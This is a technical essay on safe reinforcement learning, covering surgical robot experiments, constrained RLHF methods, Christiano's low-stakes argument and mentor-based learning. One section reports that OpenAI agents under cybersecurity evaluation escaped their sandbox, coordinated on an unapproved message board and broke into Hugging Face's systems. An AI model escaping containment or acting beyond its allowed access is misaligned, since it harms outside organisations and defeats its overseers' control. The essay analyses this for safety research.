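The agents in the safety-constrained surgical experiments described here learned in simulators, where these problems don't arise. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, trained an agent to steer a small camera through a simulated colon. The main danger is perforation, a hole in the colon wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the end and lost 0.01 for touching the wall, so finishing was worth as much as avoiding 1,000 touches.

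They then added a CMDP constraint with a cost of 1 for each step in contact with the wall and a threshold of 500 per episode. A Lagrangian method brought the average cost below 500 after about 300 episodes, while the same algorithm without the constraint stayed above 500. Both versions reached the end of the colon every time. Because the cost counts steps in contact and not force, a gentle touch and a dangerous push can have the same cost, as in the *CRAX* benchmark.

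Corsi and colleagues did not rely on this average. They used formal verification, a mathematical check that covers every input in a specified range instead of a sample. The agent sees the camera image as 16 brightness values between 0 and 1, and a bright edge usually means that the wall is close. The four rules required the agent not to turn up, down, left or right when that side of the image was bright. They checked 300 policies from each method:

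| Rule | Policies that break it, without the constraint | Policies that break it, with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Do not turn up towards a bright area | 300 | 221 |
| Do not turn down | 246 | 198 |
| Do not turn left | 80 | 53 |
| Do not turn right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that obey all four rules | 0 | 3 |

The constraint helped, but 99 per cent of the constrained policies still failed at least one check. For the three that passed, the proof is stronger than any number of test runs, because no combination of brightness values in the specified ranges makes them turn the wrong way. But "bright" means a value of at least 0.8 and "free of obstacles" a value of at most 0.6, so the proof doesn't cover a wall with a brightness of 0.7. It also can't show that a bright area is the wall, or that a colon with fluid or polyps looks like the simulated one.

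*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) studied a different task, in which a simulated robot arm had to grasp the fat over a kidney and lift it to expose a tumour, without leaving a safe area or hitting organs and bones. The paper used a penalty of 1 for each violation instead of a CMDP constraint. The agent's ordinary reward per step lay between −1 and 0, so the penalty for hitting the spine was no larger than the difference between the best and the worst ordinary step.

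For each of 11 limits on the arm's movement, Pore and colleagues calculated the share of possible inputs for which the policy would choose a forbidden movement. The penalty reduced the average from 27.02 to 3.07 per cent. Nine limits had no violations, but the share for the limit in the direction of the spine was still 24.4 per cent. If that limit counted ten times as much as each of the others, the average would be 12.7 per cent.

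These percentages are shares of inputs, not of operations, but Pore and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This is valid only if the robot meets dangerous inputs no more often than the percentages suggest. It rarely met them in 1,000 simulated runs, but a real operation might produce other inputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023) points out that the agent needs the tissue's exact position and copes poorly with a patient who moves.

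Training a policy with an incomplete list of limits can make it violate a missing limit more often. Pore and colleagues trained one policy with only three of the limits. It never violated those three, but it violated a fourth for 100 per cent of the inputs, compared with 29.8 per cent for a policy trained with no limits.

### Removed organs and live animals

Robots have performed surgical tasks on animals without a learned policy. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that in 2022 a robot called STAR joined two ends of bowel in four live pigs, but that it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan.

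The best-known learning system, SRT-H (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses imitation. A planner chooses the next step or a correction in words, and a second network moves the instruments (details in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*). The system was trained on about 17 hours of recordings of people steering the robot through operations on 34 gallbladder specimens from pigs. It then completed all 17 clipping and cutting steps on eight new specimens, pausing when a person had to load clips or change a tool. It took about 41 per cent longer than an expert surgeon. For that comparison, the researchers modified the instruments not to clip or cut, so that the surgeon and the robot could use the same specimens.

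A removed gallbladder doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. Eight successes with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

In 2025, a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong used reinforcement learning policies to control a surgical robot in a live animal. The team trained the policies by trial and error entirely in a simulator, then transferred them to the robot without further training. CUHK (2025) reports that the robot held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels. A company text, MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery*, specifies that the animal was a single pig of about 30 kg and that humans supervised the robot. Despite the word "Clinical" in the title, there were no human patients.

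Yee and colleagues went further in 2026, because their robot also cut tissue with electric current. They compared 31 designs in a simulator before choosing one. The average error in copying surgeons was a poor guide to rare, dangerous movements. Making more of the image network trainable reduced that error from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated episodes in which an instrument pushed more than 10 mm away from its entry point in the body rose from 6 to 69 per cent.

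In three of four live rabbits, the policy removed the appendix without the surgeon touching the instruments. It was in control for 66 seconds in total. The surgeon told the policy which phase the operation was in, because the program for recognising the phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 per cent of the time. The instruments never moved more than 0.84 mm from their entry points, and the system would have aborted at 5 mm. Current could flow only if the policy requested it twice in a row, the jaws were closed and a human operator gave permission. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

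| Work | Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pore and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a penalty | Simulator | Forbidden movement for 3.07 per cent of inputs on average |
| Corsi and colleagues | Constrained reinforcement learning | Simulator | 3 of 300 policies passed all checks |
| Kim and colleagues | Imitation | Removed pig organs | 8 of 8 completed |
| CUHK | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | One live pig | Three assisting tasks completed |
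| Yee and colleagues | Imitation | Live rabbits | 3 of 4 completed |

None of these systems operated on a patient or explored on living tissue, so their safety did not depend on the theorems about safe exploration.

### How surgeons and regulators limit harm during learning

Surgeons learn partly by operating on patients, and some patients have been harmed as a result. In the series by Schmidt and colleagues, the rate of duct injuries was 0.68 per cent overall but fell to 0.14 per cent in the last period. At that lower rate, 2,500 operations would have led to three or four injuries instead of 17. *Post-cholecystectomy bile duct injuries* describes a similar pattern across the profession, with a rate of 0.4 to 0.6 per cent when laparoscopy was new and about 0.2 per cent once surgeons had more experience. *Post Cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in an Acute Setting* instead gives a steady rate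 of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent over three decades. If the threshold had been the rate for open surgery, 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the early years of laparoscopy would count as a large positive violation.

Supervision reduces the harm from each attempt. A trainee starts with the easier parts of an operation while an experienced surgeon watches and can take over. Supervision therefore lowers the pessimistic estimate w in the mixing rule. If a supervisor reliably stopped 19 out of 20 duct injuries, even a policy that always targeted the wrong duct would injure only 5 per cent of patients. With the threshold of 0.003, the robot could then use the policy on one patient in 48 instead of one in 998. But the supervisor has to notice the error in time, and the surgeons in the Hungarian series overlooked many of their own errors.

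Staged testing can also lower w. Developers usually test a new device on models and animals before a small first trial in patients. Sixty operations without a duct injury would support a ceiling of 5 per cent on the injury rate, but only for the kind of tissue used in the test. Results may not carry over to other settings. In tests by Yee and colleagues, the chosen design pushed too far from the entry point in 19 per cent of simulated episodes but never on dead or live rabbits, while the program for recognising phases did much worse outside the simulator. They also set limits in advance that the policy had to meet on recorded operations before it could operate on a live animal. It could activate the current wrongly in at most 5 per cent of cases but miss an activation in up to 30 per cent, because a missed activation is easier to correct.

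Clinical trials can also have stopping rules, which end the trial when harm reaches a limit set in advance. Suppose a trial plans to treat 100 patients but stops at the second major duct injury. If the robot's true rate is 5 per cent, the trial has a 96 per cent chance of stopping early. If the rate is 0.4 per cent, twice the surgeons' rate, the chance is only 6 per cent. The rule is thus poor at detecting a moderately worse robot, but it limits the number of injured patients to two however dangerous the robot is, which zero violation does not do.

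The limit of two holds only if doctors discover each injury before the next operation. If an injury takes two weeks to appear and the robot treats two patients every working day, it operates on another 20 patients in that time. The trial could wait two weeks after each patient, but 100 patients would then take almost four years, and the doctors would still miss injuries that take longer to appear.

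## Does the assumption hold for language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

A chatbot can write a dangerous answer during training without hurting anyone, because only a scoring program and perhaps a few paid raters will read it. Researchers therefore applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models to control what the finished model writes, not to protect people during training. Protection during training matters once the model is an agent that can run programs and access the internet.

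### Safe RLHF: a limit on average harmfulness

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to commit a crime is harmless, but it doesn't help the person who asked.

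In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead gave each answer two scores, a reward and a cost. Crowdworkers checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness. One network learned the reward from the helpfulness rankings, and another learned the cost from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with positive values for harmful answers and negative values for harmless ones. In the terms of a CMDP, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and an episode lasts one step.

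Dai and colleagues started by requiring that no answer to any prompt have a cost above zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and enforced the limit with a Lagrangian method. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still called this the standard form of constrained RLHF.

The average hides even more here than it did for the warehouse robot, because a language model's costs can be negative. Suppose a model gives 99 harmless answers with a cost of −5 each and one terrible answer with a cost of 400. The average cost is −0.95, which meets a threshold of zero. Markov's inequality limited how often the robot could have a very bad episode, but it requires costs that are never negative, so it doesn't apply here.

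The method still worked well on average. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts harmful, down from 53.08 per cent. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for the cost. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight. But the constraint can only be as good as the learned cost, and the network they used for evaluation mislabelled about one answer in seven as safe or unsafe.

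The learned cost also says little about severity. The network learns from comparisons, using the formula

probability that raters find answer A more harmful than B = 1 / (1 + e^(C(B) − C(A)))

where C is the cost of an answer. If A's cost is 5 points higher, the formula predicts that 99.3 per cent of raters will find A more harmful. With a difference of 10 points, it predicts 99.995 per cent. Instructions for a mass poisoning might therefore score only 5 or 10 points above a crude insult, because the score reflects how reliably people rank the two answers and not how many people each could hurt. In practice such costs stay within a modest range, but that reflects the scoring and not the possible harm.

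### Limits on more than the average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) added a statistical test. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains a model on the others under a pessimistic cost constraint. It then measures the cost of the model's answers to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper confidence limit on the average. If this limit is above the threshold, the method returns no model, and the developer can go back to the old one. The theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ.

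In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, every model passed the test and none turned out to be unsafe. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, just under the promised limit of 10 per cent. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

The theorem assumes that the average of the measured costs follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for a large sample unless rare answers have enormous costs. Suppose a model's answers normally have a cost of −5, but one in 100,000 helps somebody do damage that the developer rates at a million. The true average is about +5, so the model is unsafe. A test on 4,000 answers, the number reserved in one of the experiments, has a 96 per cent chance of including no such answer. In that case, the program measures an average of −5 with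 no variation and approves the model.

Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't require a normal distribution, but it does require bounded costs. If costs have a range of 20 points, the inequality adds an allowance of 0.34 to the average of 4,000 answers at this confidence level. If the range is a million points, the allowance is about 17,000, and the developer would need about 46 billion test answers before a model with a measured average of −5 could pass.

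The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and that prompts rare in training may become common.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes RAD, a method that compares the whole distribution of costs for the model in training with that of the model it started from. This is like sorting 100 answers from each model by cost and comparing them rank by rank. Ideally, the new model's answer has a lower cost at every rank, but the actual constraint requires the improvements, averaged over all ranks, to reach a set amount, which was 10 points in the experiments. The designer can give the worst ranks more weight, and one choice of weights corresponds to the CVaR, the average cost over the worst share of answers.

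This constraint counts improvements at the ranks where the new model is better but does not subtract losses at the ranks where it is worse. Suppose a model improved by 20 points at 99 ranks and got worse by a million at the last. With equal weights, it would still meet the constraint, because its average improvement would be 19.8 when the loss is ignored. The theorem about tail risk therefore adds the condition that no rank gets worse. The paper reports that typically almost no ranks are worse by the end of training, but this is not guaranteed.

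The table compares four versions of RAD with Safe RLHF. The learned cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, another language model chose the less harmful of two answers. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench: better than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
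| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, a single rank | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The paper describes RAD's share of safe answers as consistently higher, but two versions of RAD had a lower average share than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had the highest share and reduced the cost of the worst answers, although its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. The cost model that judged whether answers were safe had also guided the training, so the HarmBench results are more independent evidence. The CVaR version's small lead on HarmBench is within the variation between training runs.

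*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach that uses no separate cost and trains the model to maximise its average reward over the worst fraction of its answers.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) aims for a limit that holds with probability 1. Its program, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and controls how it generates each answer. InferenceGuard gives every answer a safety budget of 10, as in the method by Sootla and colleagues, and subtracts costs as the text grows. At each stage the language model generates several continuations, and InferenceGuard keeps the most promising ones that seem likely to stay within the budget.

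InferenceGuard kept all test answers within the budget when used with a model that had already gone through Safe RLHF. With a model that had no safety training, it kept 91.04 per cent within the budget, so about one answer in eleven exceeded a limit described in the paper's title as almost sure. As with the method by Sootla and colleagues, the theorem assumes an infinite penalty that some policy can avoid with certainty, but the program uses a finite penalty. InferenceGuard also tries only a limited number of continuations and relies partly on a learned prediction of what will be safe.

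The assumption that a safe policy exists is quite plausible for text, because a model can refuse or stop writing. Ji and colleagues saw a competing method stay within the budget by keeping most of its answers very short, which made them less useful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged, but weighs reward against cost instead of tracking a budget.

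None of these methods guarantees anything about the answers a model writes during training, and there is little need for such a guarantee when the model is a chatbot in a laboratory.

### From answers to actions

An agent with tools can do harm even if no one reads its output. If it deletes a customer's files, the damage is done before anyone scores the episode. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *RUBAS* that tools create safety problems that come from acting in the world, not just from producing text. Their method scores a complete run on whether the agent used its tools safely, gave them safe inputs, produced a safe final response, and was helpful. They report better safety than standard methods, with competitive usefulness.

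*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also scores complete runs and trains the agent to maximise the average of a combined reward. The reward covers safe tool use and justified refusals, so the agent can learn to check before it acts. But the method sets no separate threshold for safety. Both methods learn from completed runs, so they can only make later runs safer.

### The low-stakes argument

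Learning from mistakes after they happen can be good enough if any small number of them matters little. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such a situation low-stakes, meaning that people care about the system's average behaviour over a long time and very little about any small number of its decisions. For this to hold, developers must be able to collect new data and retrain AI systems before the systems can seize resources or corrupt their own training.

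A common worry is that AI systems will meet situations unlike those they trained on. In the low-stakes setting, developers don't have to anticipate all of these situations. The system may do badly when conditions change, but it adapts as developers keep training it on the decisions it faces. If each bad decision does little harm, the harm done while it adapts is also small.

Christiano expresses this as a regret bound. Let H be the most that one decision can matter, k the number of decisions the system makes before the developers can retrain it, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within the order of

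H × k × √T

The average loss per decision is then about H × k / √T, which shrinks as T grows. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions between updates and no decision can do more than one unit of harm. After a million decisions, the average loss is at most about 0.1, ignoring constants. If one decision can do 1,000 units of harm, that bound rises to 100, and the agent must make a trillion decisions before it falls to 0.1.

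H thus has the same role as the cost bound B in a CMDP, and the number of decisions needed again grows with the square of H. But H also includes the later effects of a decision. Christiano defines it by comparing the expected value of everything that follows two different decisions, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. If a decision leads into a trap, H includes the whole future loss, even when the cost of each step is small. A small H therefore means both that costs are bounded and that the system can recover from its errors.

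The argument also supposes that the developers have a good measure of how well each decision turned out. Without one, the situation could deteriorate through thousands of low-stakes decisions that nobody understands. The proof of the √T bound requires a convex loss function, which has no local minima worse than the global minimum. Neural networks don't meet this condition, but Christiano thinks that similar behaviour is likely in practice.

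He proposes the low-stakes setting as an easier subproblem because it separates finding a good training objective from preventing rare disasters. He doesn't expect the assumption to hold in practice, and he leaves the high-stakes case open as a separate problem.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A developer can make decisions low-stakes during training and testing by isolating the agent. If the agent works on a copy of a computer system with no connection to the outside, the worst it can do is ruin the copy, which the developer can delete and replace. As long as the isolation holds, the cost bound is small whatever the agent does, and a reset undoes all of the agent's effects.

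In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped such an environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says this happened during cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered the systems of other organisations.

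Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

An OpenAI technical report published in August found that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Three outside researchers also spent six days at OpenAI to form their own view. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board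 nobody had approved.

The incident contradicts three parts of the low-stakes assumption, most obviously the cost bound. Inside the test environment, the possible damage depended on what the developer had put there, but once the agents reached the internet, it depended on the defences of every system they could find.

The episodes were also not separate, because agents that share a message board can pass on what they find and build on each other's work. An estimate of the danger based on one agent working alone would therefore have been too low, just as an estimate based on single stopped taxis would be.

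Finally, the models were corrected late, although warning signs in the preceding weeks had given a chance to correct them sooner. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If each message counts as a decision and nobody intervened before the last one, k was at least 70,000. With H = 1, Christiano's bound on the average loss would then fall below one unit per decision only after about five billion decisions.

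The incident happened during an evaluation of what the model could do on cyberattack tasks with reduced safeguards, so it does not show how often an agent would break out during ordinary training. The Decoder reports that METR, where two of the three outside researchers work, wants independent investigators to be able to search training data, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

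Training relies on isolation for the same reason, though, and it usually involves many more episodes. If an agent escapes in one episode out of a million, the chance of an escape is 0.1 per cent in an evaluation with 1,000 episodes, while a training run with ten million episodes would have about ten escapes on average. Training can also make escapes more frequent if the agent earns a higher reward by escaping. Axios writes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

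In the theory's terms, the break-in was a recoverable error, since Hugging Face contained it and OpenAI could investigate and change its safeguards. But the harm stayed limited partly because Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it, which neither the agents' training nor their test environment had ensured.

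## What can take the place of the bound?

A bound on violations lets an agent try an unknown action because it limits the harm one trial can do. Without a usable bound, something else has to prevent ruinous trials. The agent can abstain in unfamiliar situations, ask a mentor what to do, or act behind a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions. Researchers have proved guarantees for all three approaches, but each proof needs its own assumption.

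### Abstaining in unfamiliar situations

Liaw and Plaut's impossibility theorems concern an agent that either commits to an existing policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Their paper calls the existing policy the "baseline", but it is the risky option, and abstaining serves as the fallback.

They also give an algorithm for this problem. It treats each situation as a point in n-dimensional space. For a run of T steps, it draws a ball of radius ln T around the most familiar situation, the origin. It calls this ball the trusted region and divides it into cubic cells with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). At each step, the agent does the following:

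1. If the situation lies outside the trusted region, it abstains.
2. Otherwise it takes the average reward of its earlier commitments in the same cell. It adds one allowance for chance, which shrinks as commitments accumulate, and another for the differences between situations within the cell.
3. If the sum is below zero, committing is almost certainly harmful everywhere in the cell, and the agent abstains there for the rest of the run. Otherwise it commits and records the reward.

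The allowance for chance is infinite in a cell with no data, so the agent commits. Inside the trusted region, it therefore explores as boldly as an ordinary learner, trying every cell it encounters at least once. The edge of the region protects it from disaster.

Suppose the situation is a single number, the difference in kilograms between the warehouse robot's load and its usual load. In a run of a million steps, the radius is 13.8, so the robot refuses any load that differs from the usual one by more than about 13.8 kg. It sorts the other loads into cells 10 grams wide and learns which it can carry. If the designer had measured the difference in grams, the robot would refuse any load that differs from the usual one by more than about 13.8 grams. So somebody has to choose a scale on which a distance of 1 is a modest change.

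### How the trusted region restores a bound

Rewards in this model have no lower limit, but they can fall by at most K per unit of distance. Since committing at the origin has a positive reward, committing at distance R loses less than K × R. The largest possible loss inside the region is about K × ln T, allowing for cells at the edge that stick out slightly. With K = 1 and T = 1,000,000 steps, this is about 14.

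The rest of the proof is much the same as with bounded costs. The agent needs only a limited number of commitments to recognise a harmful cell, and each commitment loses a limited amount. The bound now grows with the length of the run, but very slowly. In a run of 10¹² steps, the agent could earn a million times more than in a run of a million steps, while the largest loss only doubles to about 28.

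The size of K still matters in any single run. With K = 100,000 and a million steps, one commitment inside the region could lose almost 1.4 million, more than the agent could earn in the whole run. The algorithm would still risk this loss, because the radius ln T does not depend on K. The theorem holds because K stays fixed as T grows, and in a long enough run even this loss is small.

The designer also has to know K and how noisy the rewards are. Liaw and Plaut list this as a limitation, and add that real rewards may jump instead of changing gradually, as when a shelf holds 50 kg but collapses under 50.1 kg.

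### What the regret bound is worth

The theorem limits the expected regret to the order of

(K + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P

where σ² measures the noise and P is the probability that a situation lies outside the trusted region. The first term covers mistakes inside the region. The second covers missed opportunities outside it, where the agent may forgo a reward of up to 1 each time it abstains.

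An agent that always abstains learns nothing and has a regret of at most T, so the theorem is informative only when its bound is below T. For two-dimensional situations, ignoring constants, the first term of the bound is T^(3/4) × (ln T)³. This is below T only when (ln T)¹² is below T, which requires about 10²⁰ steps. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each take a step every six seconds would need about 19 billion years to take that many. In one dimension, 24 million steps are enough, but three dimensions require about 10³⁹ steps.

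The numbers are so large because the agent learns about each cell separately. In two dimensions, a run of a million steps has about 600,000 cells, so the agent could spend more than half the run trying each one once. Liaw and Plaut point out that a better algorithm could use the results from neighbouring cells, or expand the trusted region around cells that prove safe. They don't expect to remove the dependence on the number of dimensions entirely, and a camera image has thousands.

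The second term grows as unfamiliar situations become more common. If distances follow a normal distribution, the term soon becomes negligible. If the distance exceeds R with probability 1/R, the agent abstains outside the region on 7 per cent of steps in a run of a million, and still on 3.6 per cent in a run of 10¹². A designer who knows this distribution can choose a larger region. With a radius of T^(1/4), or 32 for a million steps, the agent would abstain outside the region on only 3 per cent of steps, but the largest possible loss would more than double. Unlike the regret bounds for CMDPs, this bound contains no safety margin.

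### Simulations of the abstention algorithm

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on one-dimensional situations in runs of up to 500,000 steps. They drew each situation x from either a normal distribution or a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The reward for committing was either always 1 or 1 − |x|, which is positive only close to the origin. They compared the algorithm with an agent that always committed, one that always abstained, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm.

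The abstention algorithm did well in all four combinations. Lipschitz UCB1 did well in three but very badly with Cauchy-distributed situations and the reward 1 − |x|. The most distant of 500,000 such situations is typically several hundred thousand units from the origin, so a single commitment there can lose about as much as an agent could earn in the whole run. With normally distributed situations, extreme distances are so rare that Lipschitz UCB1, an optimistic algorithm, did well without caution.

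The theorem's bound for these runs, with constants left out, would be over a million, twice the trivial bound, so the algorithm performed far better than the proof guarantees. But the tests satisfied the theorem's assumptions exactly. Rewards changed gradually, the agent's actions didn't affect the situations it met later, and abstaining was always harmless. In other settings abstaining can be dangerous, as when a car stops on a railway crossing.

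### Asking a mentor

An agent that abstains learns nothing about the situation it avoided. A mentor can tell it what to do there, so the agent can learn without trying dangerous actions itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. At each step t, its action has a probability μₜ of avoiding catastrophe, provided none has happened yet. The probability of getting through the whole run is the product

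μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The model needs no cost bound because it represents only whether a catastrophe happens, not how bad it is.

Without the bound, an agent needs a stricter goal than usual. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, so an agent may make 1,000 mistakes in a million steps. If each mistake has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of avoiding one is about 0.004 per cent. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as runs get longer. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

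The agent never observes the probabilities μₜ, only the action the mentor takes when asked. To apply that answer elsewhere, the agent relies on local generalization, the assumption that if it uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the resulting safety differs from that of the mentor's own choice there by at most K times the distance between the two situations. As with abstention, K limits how quickly danger can increase.

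### Why a few questions are not enough

Local generalization alone cannot replace the bound. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

In the proof, the situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The interval consists of many equal sections, and a separate coin toss decides which action is right in each. The right action is always safe, while the wrong one is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is K divided by twice the number of sections. When the mentor answers in one section, the agent learns nothing about the others.

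Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, K is 1, and there are 31,600 sections. It has no answer for at least 97 per cent of the sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about 484,000 times. A wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 126,000, but together these risks reduce the agent's chance of survival to 2 per cent. With 100 million steps, 10,000 questions and a million sections, its chance of survival is about four in a million. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps, because with too few sections the agent can ask about all of them, and with too many the individual mistakes are almost harmless.

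### Mentors whose policy the agent can learn

The mentor in this proof follows an arbitrarily complicated rule, but a positive result is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of sufficiently simple policies. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor stops the robot whenever somebody is closer than a certain distance, but does not know the distance. This class has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it would stop for a distant person but drive on towards a closer one.

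If the class has a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that situations not be too concentrated in any small region. An adversary may choose the situations if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure of simplicity.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. It asks the mentor on a random sample of steps to keep testing the candidates. It also asks when the picked policy proposes an action that the mentor has never chosen in a situation close enough to the current one. Otherwise, it follows the policy.

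The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the danger of each one. In one dimension, with a million steps and K = 1, and with constants and logarithms left out, the agent makes up to 100 mistakes, each with a risk of up to 1 in 10,000. Together they add 1 per cent to the mentor's risk. The following table applies the same formulas to more dimensions:

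| Dimensions | Added risk over a million steps | Share of steps with a question | Steps needed before the share falls to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10¹² |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 10⁸⁴ |

The added risk is also proportional to K, so with K = 100, even the first row would give no guarantee. Without local generalization, a single mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding catastrophe is then impossible even when the mentor's policy is simple.

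Whether local generalization is realistic depends on how the agent represents situations. In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a representation that records only size would violate the assumption. A better representation would place the two spots far apart. The algorithm needs a reliable way to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, but it need not know K or construct such a representation.

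### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot can avoid catastrophe by never leaving its loading bay, but then it makes no deliveries. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to cover total reward in Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's.

The proof treats an action as a catastrophe if it leads the agent somewhere the mentor's action would not have led. Suppose the total probability of catastrophe over the whole run is at most q. At any step, the agent is then in a worse state than the mentor with a probability of roughly q, and it can lose at most 1 per step, so the total loss from being in worse states is at most about q × T. Since q approaches zero as runs get longer, this loss grows more slowly than T. The argument works because the agent never observes the probabilities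 of catastrophe. Its behaviour cannot depend on them, so one guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization.

Regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors. In one dimension, over a million steps, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions and earn about 32,000 fewer units of reward than the mentor. In ten dimensions, both numbers rise to about 530,000. Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for problems with infinitely many states where every error is recoverable. In this respect, irreversibility therefore does not make learning much slower when the agent has a mentor.

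The mentor replaces resets, but the proof still relies on rewards lying between 0 and 1 at every step. The model covers a robot that falls down a lift shaft, but not one that starts a fire next door and can do unlimited damage there in one step.

Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues in 2019, required a finite number of states, so that an agent could eventually ask about each. Kosoy's agent can also do better than its mentor, approaching the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

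### The cost and reliability of the mentor

All of Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor causes a catastrophe once in a million steps on average, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million steps without one, and an agent that adds one percentage point of risk has a 36 per cent chance. They write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

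The mentor also has to be available whenever the agent asks, because the agent needs the answer before it acts. If each step lasts six seconds, a million steps take 69 days, and the 100,000 questions in the table's first row would arrive once a minute on average, day and night. Many robots could also need the mentor at once, as Waymo's cars needed their remote operators during the power cut in San Francisco.

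The theorems assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, always giving the same answer in the same situation. People are less consistent, and they may find unfamiliar situations as hard as the agent does. For example, a surgeon mentoring a robot cannot warn it about a bile duct injury that the surgeon has overlooked.

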